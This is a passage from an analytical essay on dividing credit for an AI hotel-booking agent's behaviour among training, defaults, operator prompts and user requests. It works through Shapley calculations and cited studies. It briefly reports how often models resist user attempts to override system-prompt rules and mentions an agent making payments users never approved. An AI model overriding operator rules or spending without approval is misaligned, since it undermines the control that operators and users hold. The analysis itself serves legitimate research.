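The study is less conclusive for the newest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten. The main pattern remained when they restricted every model to the same 28 requests. They used a language model to classify the responses. In a check of 105 responses from the three frontier models, one human rater agreed with the final labels 68.6 percent of the time.

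### Why an empty system prompt is not neutral

Deleting the whole system prompt avoids having to choose replacement text. It also removes information about where the model is running, which can change how the model behaves. Consumer products usually supply a system prompt, so a call without one is more likely to come from a programmer testing the model directly. A model could have learned in training to behave differently in that situation, for example by asking fewer questions before it acts.

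Developers want their models to take context into account. Anthropic generally prefers judgment that Claude can adapt to new situations over strict rules, and it lists limited knowledge of the deployment context among the reasons a model may behave unsafely. A model with no operator prompt still has to settle on some behaviour, whether it relies on judgment or on the kind of defaults that OpenAI describes, and training partly determines that behaviour. An outcome measured with an empty prompt therefore shows what the developer's choices produce without operator instructions, not what the agent would do free of outside influence.

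In the hotel case, deleting the operator's whole prompt would remove both the instruction to "prefer partner hotels" and any sign that a hotel-booking service is running the agent, so the result would combine the effects of both. Replacing it with a short prompt such as "You book hotels for customers" would remove the instruction but keep the context. The analyst should also check what text the model received, since some software may insert a standard message when the system prompt is blank.

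In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) compared empty, short and full product prompts using the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. They gave eight models an empty system prompt, three very short ones and four longer ones from a public collection of the prompts used in DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. For each combination of model and system prompt, they ran ten neutral wordings of the task ten times each, for up to 100 decisions.

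Most models tended to split the money equally whatever the system prompt, whereas people in earlier experiments gave away about 28 percent on average. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" usually changed little. Some of the product prompts had larger effects, and these depended on the model. Einwiller and colleagues present the splits in plots and describe the effects in words:

| Model | Reported response to the system prompts |
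|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Little change under any of them |
| DeepSeek V3 | More generous with DeepSeek's product prompt |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | More generous with DeepSeek's and Grok's product prompts |
| GPT-4.1 mini | More generous with DeepSeek's and Grok's product prompts |
| Llama 3 70B | More generous with the same two prompts in one passage, no significant change in another |
| Mixtral 8x7B | An exception to the finding that short prompts change little |

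The paper doesn't single out an effect of the system prompt on Grok 3 Mini or Qwen 2.5 7B, though Qwen favoured itself more often than the other models did. Claude's product prompt caused no significant changes in any model.

The conflicting descriptions of Llama make its result hard to use. DeepSeek's result is also uncertain, because Einwiller and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the model stayed very close to an equal split in every setting. Each model converted its own open-ended answer into the final figures. The researchers excluded refusals and invalid answers, so a system prompt that caused more refusals could change which decisions they counted.

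Even so, the study suggests that the choice between an empty prompt and a one-line prompt often matters less than the choice between either of them and a full product prompt. Mixtral was an exception, and the models tested are now old. An analyst can easily check this by running the agent with an empty prompt, a one-line description of its job and a standard product prompt. If all three give similar outcomes, the analyst doesn't need to decide which one is neutral.

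### Keeping the task when the user's clause goes

An agent usually still has a task without its system prompt, but not without the user's message. If the analyst deleted the whole message, including the request for a hotel, the agent would book nothing. Every other layer's effect would then depend on the request, and the user would get a large share of the credit just for asking for a hotel. To measure the effect of "take the first suitable one without asking me", the analyst has to keep the request and remove only that clause, as in the hotel table.

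Lauziere and colleagues did this by keeping "3+2=" in every prompt. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same (for example, writing a blog post about Japan) and varied the instructions about length or language.

Real messages can be harder to separate. In "grab me the first decent hotel in Lyon", the same words make the request and tell the agent not to search for long. To remove that instruction, the analyst has to rewrite the message as something like "book me a hotel in Lyon", which changes its tone as well as its content. Even small changes in wording can strongly affect what a model does, as they did with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the dictator game. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Averaging over several versions of the bare request, as Einwiller and colleagues did, makes the result less dependent on one choice of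 words.

Removing a clause can also change what happens after the first message. If the instruction no longer includes "without asking me", the agent may stop to ask for approval, and an automated test has no customer to answer it. Always replying "yes" will probably produce more partner bookings than asking to see other hotels first. If nobody replies, the run ends without a booking. The analyst should write a standard reply in advance and use it in every coalition where the agent asks. Part of the clause's measured effect will still depend on that reply.

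Sometimes people object to the request itself. If a user asks an agent to break into a bank account, removing the request without replacing it would be a weak test of the user's contribution, because any agent does nothing without a request. A better baseline is a legitimate request with the same general aim. The bank-hacking experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* included a user who asked the system only to obtain money. Comparing that request with an explicit order to hack would show how much the order contributed.

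### When the system prompt and the user conflict

Researchers have measured the combined effect of system prompts and user instructions most often when the two conflict. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. The models followed the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time on average. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, they passed 96.6 percent of the tests.

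McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the system prompt stated its rule. The first version stated it directly. The second added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also prescribed the wording of a refusal, and a model passed only if it kept the rule and gave that refusal. The first column below covers all 499 scenarios, while the others cover 99 basic scenarios in which the user directly asked the model to break the rule.

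| Model | All scenarios | Rule stated directly | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule with set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

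The reinforcing clauses added 14.9 points on average, and 37.5 points for Qwen, so "the effect of the operator's rule" is ambiguous unless the analyst says which text counts as the rule. Deleting the reinforced version measures the combined effect of the rule and the clauses, while replacing it with the direct version measures the effect of the clauses alone. The drop in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that models broke the original rule more often, since they could also fail by refusing in different words.

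Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models stayed within the system prompt's limits on topics and opinions in 93.8 percent of cases. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5 percent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2 percent of the time. For an agent that can spend money, rules about tools matter most, so an average across all kinds of rule could misrepresent how much control the operator has.

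Earlier models did much worse on simpler conflicts. Geng and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on 1,200 combinations of a task and two incompatible instructions, such as answering in English or in French. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the models followed the system prompt 9.6 to 45.8 percent of the time on average, depending on the model. Without a conflict, they followed the instruction 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time. The newer models averaged 84.5 percent on McCauley and colleagues' rules about format and wording, which suggests improvement. But the two studies used different tasks and scoring, so the difference doesn't measure progress precisely.

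None of these percentages is a share of credit, because a conflict test measures only what the agent does when both instructions are present. To divide credit between them, the analyst also needs to know what the agent does with only the system rule, with only the user's contrary instruction, and with neither. Suppose an operator tells an agent to answer in English, a user asks for French, and the agent answers in English. The rule made the difference if the agent would have answered this user in French without it, but if the agent would have answered in English anyway, the rule made no difference in this case, even though the test would record that the agent obeyed it.

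To help with this problem, Geng and colleagues ran a baseline that put both instructions in the user's message, so that neither had the authority of the system prompt, and measured which one each model tended to follow. The models were much more likely to follow some instructions than others, whichever one was supposed to take priority. Moving the text separates the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of its position. For the hotel agent, the analyst could move "prefer partner hotels" into the user's message. If partner bookings stayed at 82 percent, putting the instruction in the system prompt would have added nothing to the effect of its wording.

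### Comparing behaviour before and after a prompt change

When an agent's behaviour changes soon after someone edits its system prompt, the previous prompt is an obvious baseline. The Grok episode of July 2025 looks like such a case, because xAI blamed the chatbot's hate speech on an update to upstream code that had brought in deprecated instructions. (xAI blamed a separate incident in May 2025 on an unauthorised change to the system prompt.) Comparing Grok before and after the July update, with the model held fixed, would give a leave-one-out effect with the earlier instructions as the baseline.

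The timing alone doesn't establish that effect. The company might have changed the model or another part of the product in the same period. Users might have behaved differently too, since people who see a chatbot produce shocking posts often try to provoke more. A prompt edit can also contain several changes, only one of which matters. An investigator could separate these possibilities by running a saved set of user messages many times with the old and new prompts on the same version of the model. Restoring the old lines one at a time would show which ones made a difference.

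Even a clear result would not settle how to divide credit between the operator and the developer, because it corresponds to only the bottom row of the hotel table. Researchers would also have to run both prompts on a differently trained model to find out how much of the change depended on training.

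## Taking away training or defaults

An agent can run without a particular line of its system prompt, but not without a trained model. To take away training, the analyst has to substitute a different model, and any substitute will also differ from the deployed model in ways unrelated to the dispute. Defaults raise a similar difficulty. A list of hotels must appear in some order, for example, so the analyst can only replace the default order with another one.

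### Six stand-ins for training

| Stand-in | Question it answers | Who could run it | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Does the action need a model at all? | Anyone, since the outcome is always zero | Everything |
| The same network with random weights | What does all the training add together? | The developer, or anyone if the design is public | Everything, since the output is gibberish |
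| The pretrained model | What did post-training add? | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | The ability to use tools and keep to a format |
| An earlier release | What did the update change? | Anyone, while the release is still available | Often pretraining, post-training and abilities together |
| Another developer's model | Would a different purchase have changed the action? | Anyone with access to both models | Almost everything about how the model was made |
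| The same model, retrained without one stage or dataset | What did that stage or dataset add? | The developer, or researchers working with small open models | The starting point of every later stage |

Taking away training could mean having no model or a network with random weights, and neither would book any hotels. In the hotel example, using either as the baseline would put a 0 in all eight cells without training and raise training's leave-one-out effect from 42 points to 82. That figure would be correct but wouldn't help settle a dispute, because taking away the electricity supply would also prevent every booking.

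Replacing trained weights with random ones is different from having no model when the outcome is a log-probability. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, so each token in a fixed text has a log-probability of about −11.5. The total to be divided therefore depends partly on the text's length.

An earlier release is a good comparison point when a complaint begins with an update. If partner bookings jumped when the developer replaced the model, the analyst can run both models with the same list, prompt and message. The comparison won't show which part of the training mattered, and it misses anything the two releases share. If both had learned to obey lines like "prefer partner hotels", training would get almost no credit for that obedience.

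A stand-in model from another developer has its own quirks, which can change the credit other layers receive. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested how the order of products affects shopping agents. In one condition, GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first-listed product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku penalised it by 35.4. If the hotel agent's stand-in was biased against first positions, the partner-first list would lower partner bookings in the cells without training, and the list order would lose credit because of another company's model.

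### Incapacity and inclination

In the hotel table, T is post-training, so the natural stand-in is the pretrained model the developer started from. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) make a similar choice in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, which divides credit among sources of preference data. Their empty coalition is the model before it learned from any of those sources.

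Pretraining mainly teaches a model to continue text, but agent software usually expects commands in an exact format. A pretrained model that gets the format wrong will book nothing. Its zero bookings reflect an inability to use the software and aren't evidence that it would have chosen a different hotel.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models three attempts at each of 100 software problems and varied the format in which the models had to write their reasoning and commands. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 4.33 percent of attempts when it had to write in JSON, a strict data format, but in 33 percent with a looser mix of Markdown and XML. MiMo-V2.5's success rate rose from 14.67 to 42 percent. The weights stayed the same, so an analyst who used JSON would have credited post-training with abilities that the pretrained models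 already had.

Qin and colleagues also began each run with three steps from a trained model's attempt at the same task. These steps raised one model's success rate from 24 to 33 percent and the other's from 28 to 42 percent. Longer openings sometimes revealed part of the solution, so the researchers used only three steps. Borrowed steps are riskier when the analyst is studying a choice. If a trained hotel agent's opening steps had already singled out the partner hotels, the stand-in would start with the inclination that the analyst wanted to remove. The opening should therefore end before the agent compares any hotels.

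An agent can also seem well behaved because it is unable to act. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested the small model Phi-4-mini on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. The official scorer couldn't parse any of the model's tool calls, so the model got 0 on every category that required a call and 100 on the category where the right answer was not to make one. A more lenient reading found attempted calls in 60 to 68 percent of the prompts that needed one. Similarly, a hotel agent that couldn't operate the payment tool would get a perfect score for never spending money without permission.

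An analyst can separate incapacity from inclination by recording completed bookings as well as partner bookings:

P(partner booking) = P(completed booking) × P(partner, given a completed booking)

With only the operator's line present, the hotel agent books a partner in 20 percent of runs, and adding training raises this to 50 percent. Suppose the pretrained model completes 80 percent of its bookings and picks the partner in a quarter of those, while the trained model completes them all and picks the partner in half. Training has then increased both the model's ability to complete bookings and its inclination to pick the partner. If ability changes first, it raises partner bookings from 20 to 25 percent, and inclination then raises them to 50. If inclination changes first, it raises them from 20 to 40 percent, and ability then raises them to 50. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution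 over the two orders, which gives 7.5 of the 30 percentage points to ability and 22.5 to inclination.

The intermediate figures are reliable only if the model would have chosen the same way in the runs it failed to finish. That may not be true if, for instance, it can only book whichever hotel comes first.

A pretrained model's abilities also depend on how its developer trained it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) notes that current open models such as the Qwen family learn to write tool calls through dedicated agentic pretraining as well as instruction tuning. *MidTool* (2026) describes a way to teach tool use in a middle phase before post-training. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. By the end of the second stage, 97 percent of its tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10 percent of the tasks. In the third stage, they added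 records of agents at work and lengthened the model's context window, and its success rate rose to 27 percent.

Two developers could therefore sell agents that behave identically and still get different credit for post-training, because one taught tool use at an earlier stage of training. An analyst comparing developers should treat everything each one did as a single layer, or choose a stand-in model by its abilities rather than by the name of its training stage.

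### Replacing a stage instead of deleting it

One remedy is to give the stand-in just enough training to do the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that two demographic groups answer differently, and varied the proportion of examples that matched each group's majority answer. They compared five sequences of training. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to reply with the number of an option, as the evaluation required. Some sequences then added DPO (which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers), GRPO (which rewards the better of several answers the model produces), or both. The experiments show what DPO and GRPO add to a fine-tuned model, but not what fine-tuning adds to an untouched pretrained model.

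For the hotel agent, a short round of fine-tuning on restaurant reservations could teach the stand-in to write valid commands. But those examples would also teach it to follow instructions, the habit that T represents, so the more the analyst helps the stand-in in this way, the less of T is missing.

Swapping one training set for another avoids this, since every version of the model has had some instruction training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They scored the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as answering a question differently when the same facts are presented another way. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared their instruction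 data. Results from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B were consistent with this.

The study also shows that the choice of stand-in can change which stage of training gets the credit. Itzhak and colleagues report both original models' scores on three biases, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores lay between −0.03 and 0.09 before instruction training and between −0.32 and 0.53 afterwards. An analyst who deleted the instruction training would give it nearly all the credit for these biases, while swapping the datasets suggests that pretraining does more to shape the overall pattern. Both results can be true, because instruction training may bring out biases whose form depends on earlier training. A score near zero may also come from a model that didn't understand the question.

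A swap measures only the difference between two datasets, so it would show no effect if both produced the same bias. The two pretrained models differ in size and design as well as data, and "pretraining" in this study covers all of those differences.

### Retraining without a stage or dataset

Retraining comes closest to showing what would have happened if the developer had made a different choice, but the analyst still has to decide what replaces the training that was removed. *Alignment Pretraining* tested how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour by training one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove discussion of AI. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, and repeats of other documents took their place so that the second model would not also have less training. On one set of test questions, the ordinary model picked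 the misaligned option 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. Each training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so even a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones is expensive to retrain.

The same experiment shows why the analyst has to rerun the later stages too. A third model was trained on extra documents about AI systems that misbehave. Before post-training, it picked the misaligned option 51 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the ordinary model. After both had the same post-training, it picked that option less often than the ordinary model. An analyst who compared only the pretrained versions would have blamed the extra documents for behaviour that they reduced in the finished model. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

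How much an early stage matters also depends on the methods that follow it. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to favour one political party's answers to different degrees, then trained each version again on a balanced mix. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version to roughly equal agreement with the two parties, while DPO on a balanced mix left each version close to where it had started. Skipping the same first round would therefore change the final model very little if supervised fine-tuning followed, but a great deal if DPO did.

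The order of DPO and GRPO also mattered. Most of the finished models leaned further towards the majority view than their training examples did. This exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came after DPO, but it stayed strong when DPO came last. The effect of GRPO therefore depends on its place in the training sequence, and removing it from one sequence doesn't measure its effect in another.

Dividing credit among n datasets normally requires 2ⁿ − 1 trained models, one for each non-empty coalition. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues show that n models are enough under ideal conditions. Their result covers DPO and similar methods, applied to one dataset at a time, and assumes that each round of training reaches its exact optimum. Each dataset then multiplies the odds between two given responses by a fixed factor, regardless of earlier training. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two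 replies. Training on dataset A alone makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the first reply, and training on dataset B alone makes them 2 to 1. Training on both must then make the odds 6 to 1, which gives the first reply a probability of about 86 percent, so there is no need to train a model on both.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the rule holds approximately at best. It also covers only datasets that all go through one kind of training. DPO and GRPO depended on each other in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason not to extend the rule to a developer's whole process.

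### Estimating the effect of a skipped stage

Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating its result from records of the original training. They define the effect of a stage A as:

τ(A) = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without A)

Here θ is the final set of weights, x is an input, and γ is a score such as the log-probability of the correct answer. "Without A" means that training skipped the updates in stage A but kept all the others. The difference is a leave-one-out effect, with the model trained without stage A as the baseline. The first term is easy to measure because the actual model exists. The method estimates the difference in four steps.

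1. For each update t in the stage, record how far it moved the weights and the optimiser's velocity, which carries momentum from earlier updates into later ones.

2. Carry this shift forward through the rest of the training. At each later update k, multiply it by a matrix M(k), which depends on the learning rate, the momentum, the weight decay and the curvature of the loss at that point.

3. Take the part of the shift that remains in the final weights, E(t), and combine it with the gradient of the score at the final model, which shows how the score responds to small changes in each weight: τ̂(t) = ∇γ(x, θ) · E(t).

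4. Add up τ̂(t) over all the updates in the stage.

A model with a single weight and no momentum or weight decay illustrates the second step. Its M(k) is 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature. If η is 0.1 and H is 2, each later update shrinks the shift by 20 percent, leaving about 11 percent of it after ten updates. If H is −2, each update enlarges the shift by 20 percent, to about six times its original size after ten. Later training can therefore erase the effect of an early update or magnify it.

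E(t) doesn't depend on the input, so an analyst can compute it once and reuse it. In principle, the analyst could then estimate training's effect on a hotel choice with and without the operator's line in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues don't test the method this way.

The method works best when skipping the stage changes the weights only slightly, and removing a whole stage is often a large change. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

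|τ(A) − τ̂(A)| ≤ ½ · L · D² · e^(2ηΛR)

D is the total size of the stage's updates, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable the training is, and R is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. L depends on how sharply the loss and the score can curve, and grows with R much more slowly than the exponential does. Doubling R squares the exponential factor, so a factor of 10 becomes 100. The formula gives the worst case, and real errors may be far smaller. It gives more reason to trust estimates for a short final stage than for pretraining.

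To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained models with a stage left out. The next stage started from the last saved model before the gap. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.9456 with the effects that retraining produced. An adapted version of an older method did almost as well, at 0.9417. The results on harder tasks were less even:

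| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The CelebA results improve towards the end of training, as the error limit would suggest, but the X-ray results are worst for the last stage. A high correlation means only that the estimates are higher for test examples on which the true effect is higher. If every estimate were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect, but any credit based on the estimates would be wrong.

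The fourth step also limits the method. Because it adds up single updates, the estimate for skipping two stages together always equals the sum of the estimates for skipping each one. Suppose two stages had both taught the hotel agent to obey operators. Skipping one would change little, but skipping both would remove the habit, and the sum would not show that loss. A table of coalitions built from these estimates could therefore contain no interaction between stages, and leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values would agree on it however strongly the stages depended on one another.

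The method can also work poorly when an influence is spread across many training batches. In one test, Zhang and colleagues planted examples that taught an image classifier a hidden trigger. The scores identified the affected batches when only a few contained these examples, but not when every batch did. A preference for partner hotels might be just as hard to trace if it came from examples scattered throughout training.

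The models were also small. The largest in the timing tests had 410 million parameters, and the researchers trained only 788,000 parameters added to it. The derivation covers stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a simple optimiser, but developers of large language models generally use others, such as Adam. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can scale to large models. They also warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data, labels and infrastructure.

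### What outsiders can run

Estimating a stage's effect in this way requires a record of how the weights changed during training, along with the optimiser's states and the settings. People outside the company rarely have any of these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an analyst without full records might reconstruct the weights' path from major checkpoints (saved copies of the model), but this would add more approximations.

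An outsider can usually run the current version of a closed commercial model and perhaps a few earlier ones. Developers rarely offer the pretrained version, and they eventually withdraw old releases. A complaint that takes two years to reach a court may concern a model that outsiders can no longer run. Even a release that is still available may now have different filters around it.

Open models allow much more, including comparing checkpoints from different training stages without any retraining. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) does this for the three post-training stages of a Tülu 3.1 model, which started as Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of mathematics problems, the last stage, a form of reinforcement learning, improved success within 16 attempts but reduced it within 256. But each comparison gives a stage's marginal contribution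 only in the order in which the stages happened, so it can't show what the last stage would have done without the one before it. Finding that out requires published data and training recipes as well as weights, which is why Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5.

In a dispute over a closed model, the developer could keep the weights from before and after each training stage and let an independent examiner run them on the developer's computers. The examiner could then measure the eight cells of the hotel table that lack post-training, and the developer wouldn't have to publish anything. The examiner would still have to deal with a pretrained model that might not be able to book a hotel.

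### Why some default always applies

Defaults are easier to change than training, but many can only be replaced by other defaults. If the developer switches off the partner-first order, the hotels will appear by price, by name or in whatever order the database returns them, and somebody chose that order too, or at least left it in place.

Permissions have the same problem. Suppose, in another invented case, that a preset lets an agent spend up to €200 without asking, and 60 percent of runs end in a payment the user never approved. The figure would be 0 percent if the agent always had to ask and 90 percent if it had no limit. Compared with always asking, the preset adds 60 percentage points and causes all the unapproved payments. Compared with no limit, it removes 30 points and prevents a third of the unapproved payments that would otherwise occur. Switching off the limit gives the agent unlimited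 permission, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

| Baseline for a default | Question it answers | Who could run it | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the preset off | What does this setting add to the fallback? | The developer, or an operator with access to the setting | Brings in a fallback with effects of its own |
| Set it at random | What does this setting do compared with one that favours no hotel? | The same, or outsiders using a copy of the booking page | May create lists that no customer would see |
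| Require an explicit choice | What would happen if someone had to decide? | The developer, with real users or scripted answers | Adds another person's decision |
| Use the industry norm | How does this product differ from its competitors? | Anyone who can find out what the norm is | Hides the effect of common practices |

A random order is often the best baseline for a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents chose among songs. In two of its three conditions, each agent saw the titles in its own random order, so a preference for early positions couldn't systematically help any one song. In the other, the songs were listed by popularity, which made it harder to tell whether an agent was responding to a song's popularity or its position. A booking service that sorts by popularity would have the same problem.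 If the partner chain was popular, it might stay near the top, and replacing the partner-first preset with a popularity order would make the preset look harmless.

Position can still affect an agent's choices when the order is randomised. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested how sellers' wording influences AI shopping agents and showed the promoted product first in half of the trials. The paper stresses that its results describe choices under a balanced order, not preferences independent of position. Suppose one agent always books the first of two hotels and another picks between them by tossing a coin. Under a random order, both book the partner hotel half the time. Putting the partner first raises the first agent's rate to 100 percent and leaves the second agent's at 50. The analyst should therefore record the results for each position as well as the average.

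Telling the agent to ignore the order is not enough. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that this instruction did not remove position bias from AI shopping agents, and that its effect varied between models. The order of tools can matter too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which agents chose between equivalent tools partly by their provider and their position in the agent's context. A developer who gives the hotel agent two booking tools has to list one first, which may affect which one the agent uses.

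Requiring the user to pick an order before the agent can search may not fully remove the default, because the developer still decides which options to offer and which comes first. A menu with "recommended" at the top might lead many users back to the partner-first list, and some of the credit for the resulting bookings would pass from the developer to the user. In an automated test, the scripted answers should ideally pick each option as often as real customers do.

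For permissions, a random setting makes less sense, because an average of runs with no limit and runs that always require approval would not match any product a company would sell. If the law or the contract requires a particular setting, the analyst can use that one. Otherwise it is better to report the effect relative to both the stricter and the looser alternatives.

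## How far the shares move when the baseline changes

The hotel table uses one set of baselines: a pretrained model for training, a list without the partner-first order, a system prompt without the operator's line and a message without the user's clause. Other baselines would be equally defensible. Changing just one baseline can cut training's share of the credit from 26.4 to 2.6 percent or raise it to 51.6 percent, even though the agent still books a partner hotel in 82 percent of runs.

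### Four divisions of the same booking

Three alternatives show how much depends on the choice. Like the table itself, all of them are invented.

- **Rival's model.** When training is absent, another developer's model runs the agent. The rival also trains its models to follow instructions, and its model reproduces 90 percent of training's effect in every coalition.
- **Usual prompt.** When the operator's line is absent, another operator's usual wording replaces it. That wording has 80 percent of the line's effect in every coalition.
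- **No model.** When training is absent, nothing runs the agent, so every value without training is 0.

The calculation for the rival's model starts with the table of values. The eight cells with training stay the same, and each of the other eight increases by 90 percent of what training adds there.

| Other layers present | Pretrained model | Deployed model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
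| U | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 20 | 50 | 47 |
| S, U | 20 | 62 | 57.8 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D, U | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D, S | 30 | 60 | 57 |
| D, S, U | 40 | 82 | 77.8 |

The interaction terms come next. The line alone now raises bookings from 10 to 47 percent, so its own term is 37 points instead of 10. The line and the user's clause together reach 57.8, which gives them a new joint term of 57.8 − 10 − 37 = 10.8. Training and the line reach 50, so their joint term falls from 30 to 50 − 10 − 37 = 3. The three-way term falls from 12 to 62 − 10 − 37 − 10.8 − 3 = 1.2. The list order's own 10 points and the 10 it shares with the clause don't involve training, so they stay the same. Splitting each term equally among its members gives:

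- Training (T): 3/2 + 1.2/3 = 1.9
- List order (D): 10 + 10/2 = 15
- Operator's line (S): 37 + 10.8/2 + 3/2 + 1.2/3 = 44.3
- User's clause (U): 10/2 + 10.8/2 + 1.2/3 = 10.8

These add up to 72, as before. The same steps for the other two baselines complete the comparison:

| Baseline | Points to divide | Training | List order | Operator's line | User's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 19 (26.4%) | 15 (20.8%) | 29 (40.3%) | 9 (12.5%) |
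| Rival's model | 72 | 1.9 (2.6%) | 15 (20.8%) | 44.3 (61.5%) | 10.8 (15.0%) |
| Usual prompt | 64 | 32.6 (50.9%) | 15 (23.4%) | 5.8 (9.1%) | 10.6 (16.6%) |
| No model | 82 | 42.3 (51.6%) | 8.3 (10.2%) | 24 (29.3%) | 7.3 (8.9%) |

The operator's share ranges from 9.1 to 61.5 percent. Training and the line each have the largest share in two of the divisions and the smallest in one. By comparison, switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values in the original table changed no layer's share by more than 1 point. The axioms can't be used to decide which division is right, because Sundararajan and Najmi found that they determine the values only after someone has chosen a baseline.

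### Why the shares move

Suppose the new baseline for a layer k reproduces a fraction λ of that layer's effect in every coalition. For each coalition C without k, the new value is:

v′(C) = (1 − λ) · v(C) + λ · v(C with k)

This splits every interaction term that includes k. A fraction 1 − λ of the term still needs k. The rest now appears without k, so it belongs to the term's other members. Layer k therefore keeps only a fraction of its old Shapley value:

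φ′(k) = (1 − λ) · φ(k)

Another member of a term worth m points used to get m/r, where r is the number of layers in the term. It now gets (1 − λ) · m/r + λ · m/(r − 1), which is a gain of:

λ · m / [r · (r − 1)]

With the usual prompt, λ is 0.8, so the line's share falls from 29 points to a fifth of that, 5.8. Training's share rises from 19 to 32.6, with 0.8 × 30/2 = 12 points coming from its joint term with the line and 0.8 × 12/6 = 1.6 from the three-way term. The user's clause also gains 1.6 points from the three-way term. The list order stays at 15 because it shares no term with the line.

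When the baseline for a layer resembles the actual layer, that layer gets less credit and the layers that work with it get more. An operator whose competitors all write similar prompts can therefore look almost irrelevant, while the developer's share nearly doubles.

The line also has 10 points of its own, which no other member can take over. The usual prompt produces 8 of those points by itself, so the agent now starts at 18 percent and only 64 points remain to divide. The total stayed at 72 with the rival's model because training has no effect alone. Because the total can change, percentages can mislead without the points next to them. The list order gets 15 points under both the original baseline and the usual prompt, but its share rises from 20.8 to 23.4 percent.

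Using no model as the baseline has the opposite effect, because it removes what the other layers could do without training. Training gains the starting 10 points, half of the list order's own 10, half of the line's own 10 and a third of the 10 that the list order shares with the clause, which raises it from 19 points to 42.3. The line loses 5 points, but its share falls by 11 percentage points because the total has also grown.

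Leave-one-out effects are steadier, because each depends only on its own layer's baseline. The operator's line has an effect of 52 points whether the stand-in for training is the pretrained model, the rival's model or no model. The effect changes only when the line's own baseline does, falling to 10.4 points with the usual prompt. A developer who proposes a different stand-in for training can't change the operator's leave-one-out effect, but can move the operator's Shapley value to anywhere between 24 and 44.3 points.

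*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for the inputs of neural networks. When a baseline removes only part of an input's effect, a joint effect breaks up into several smaller ones that involve fewer inputs. Using the rival's model as the baseline does this to the 30 points that training shared with the line, and 27 of them now appear to come from the line alone. Ren and colleagues treat this as a mistake because they think removing an input should remove all its joint effects. With layers, it is a mistake only if the question was what instruction training does in total. If the operator would otherwise have bought the rival's model, those 27 points would have appeared without this developer.

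### Fitting the baseline to a question

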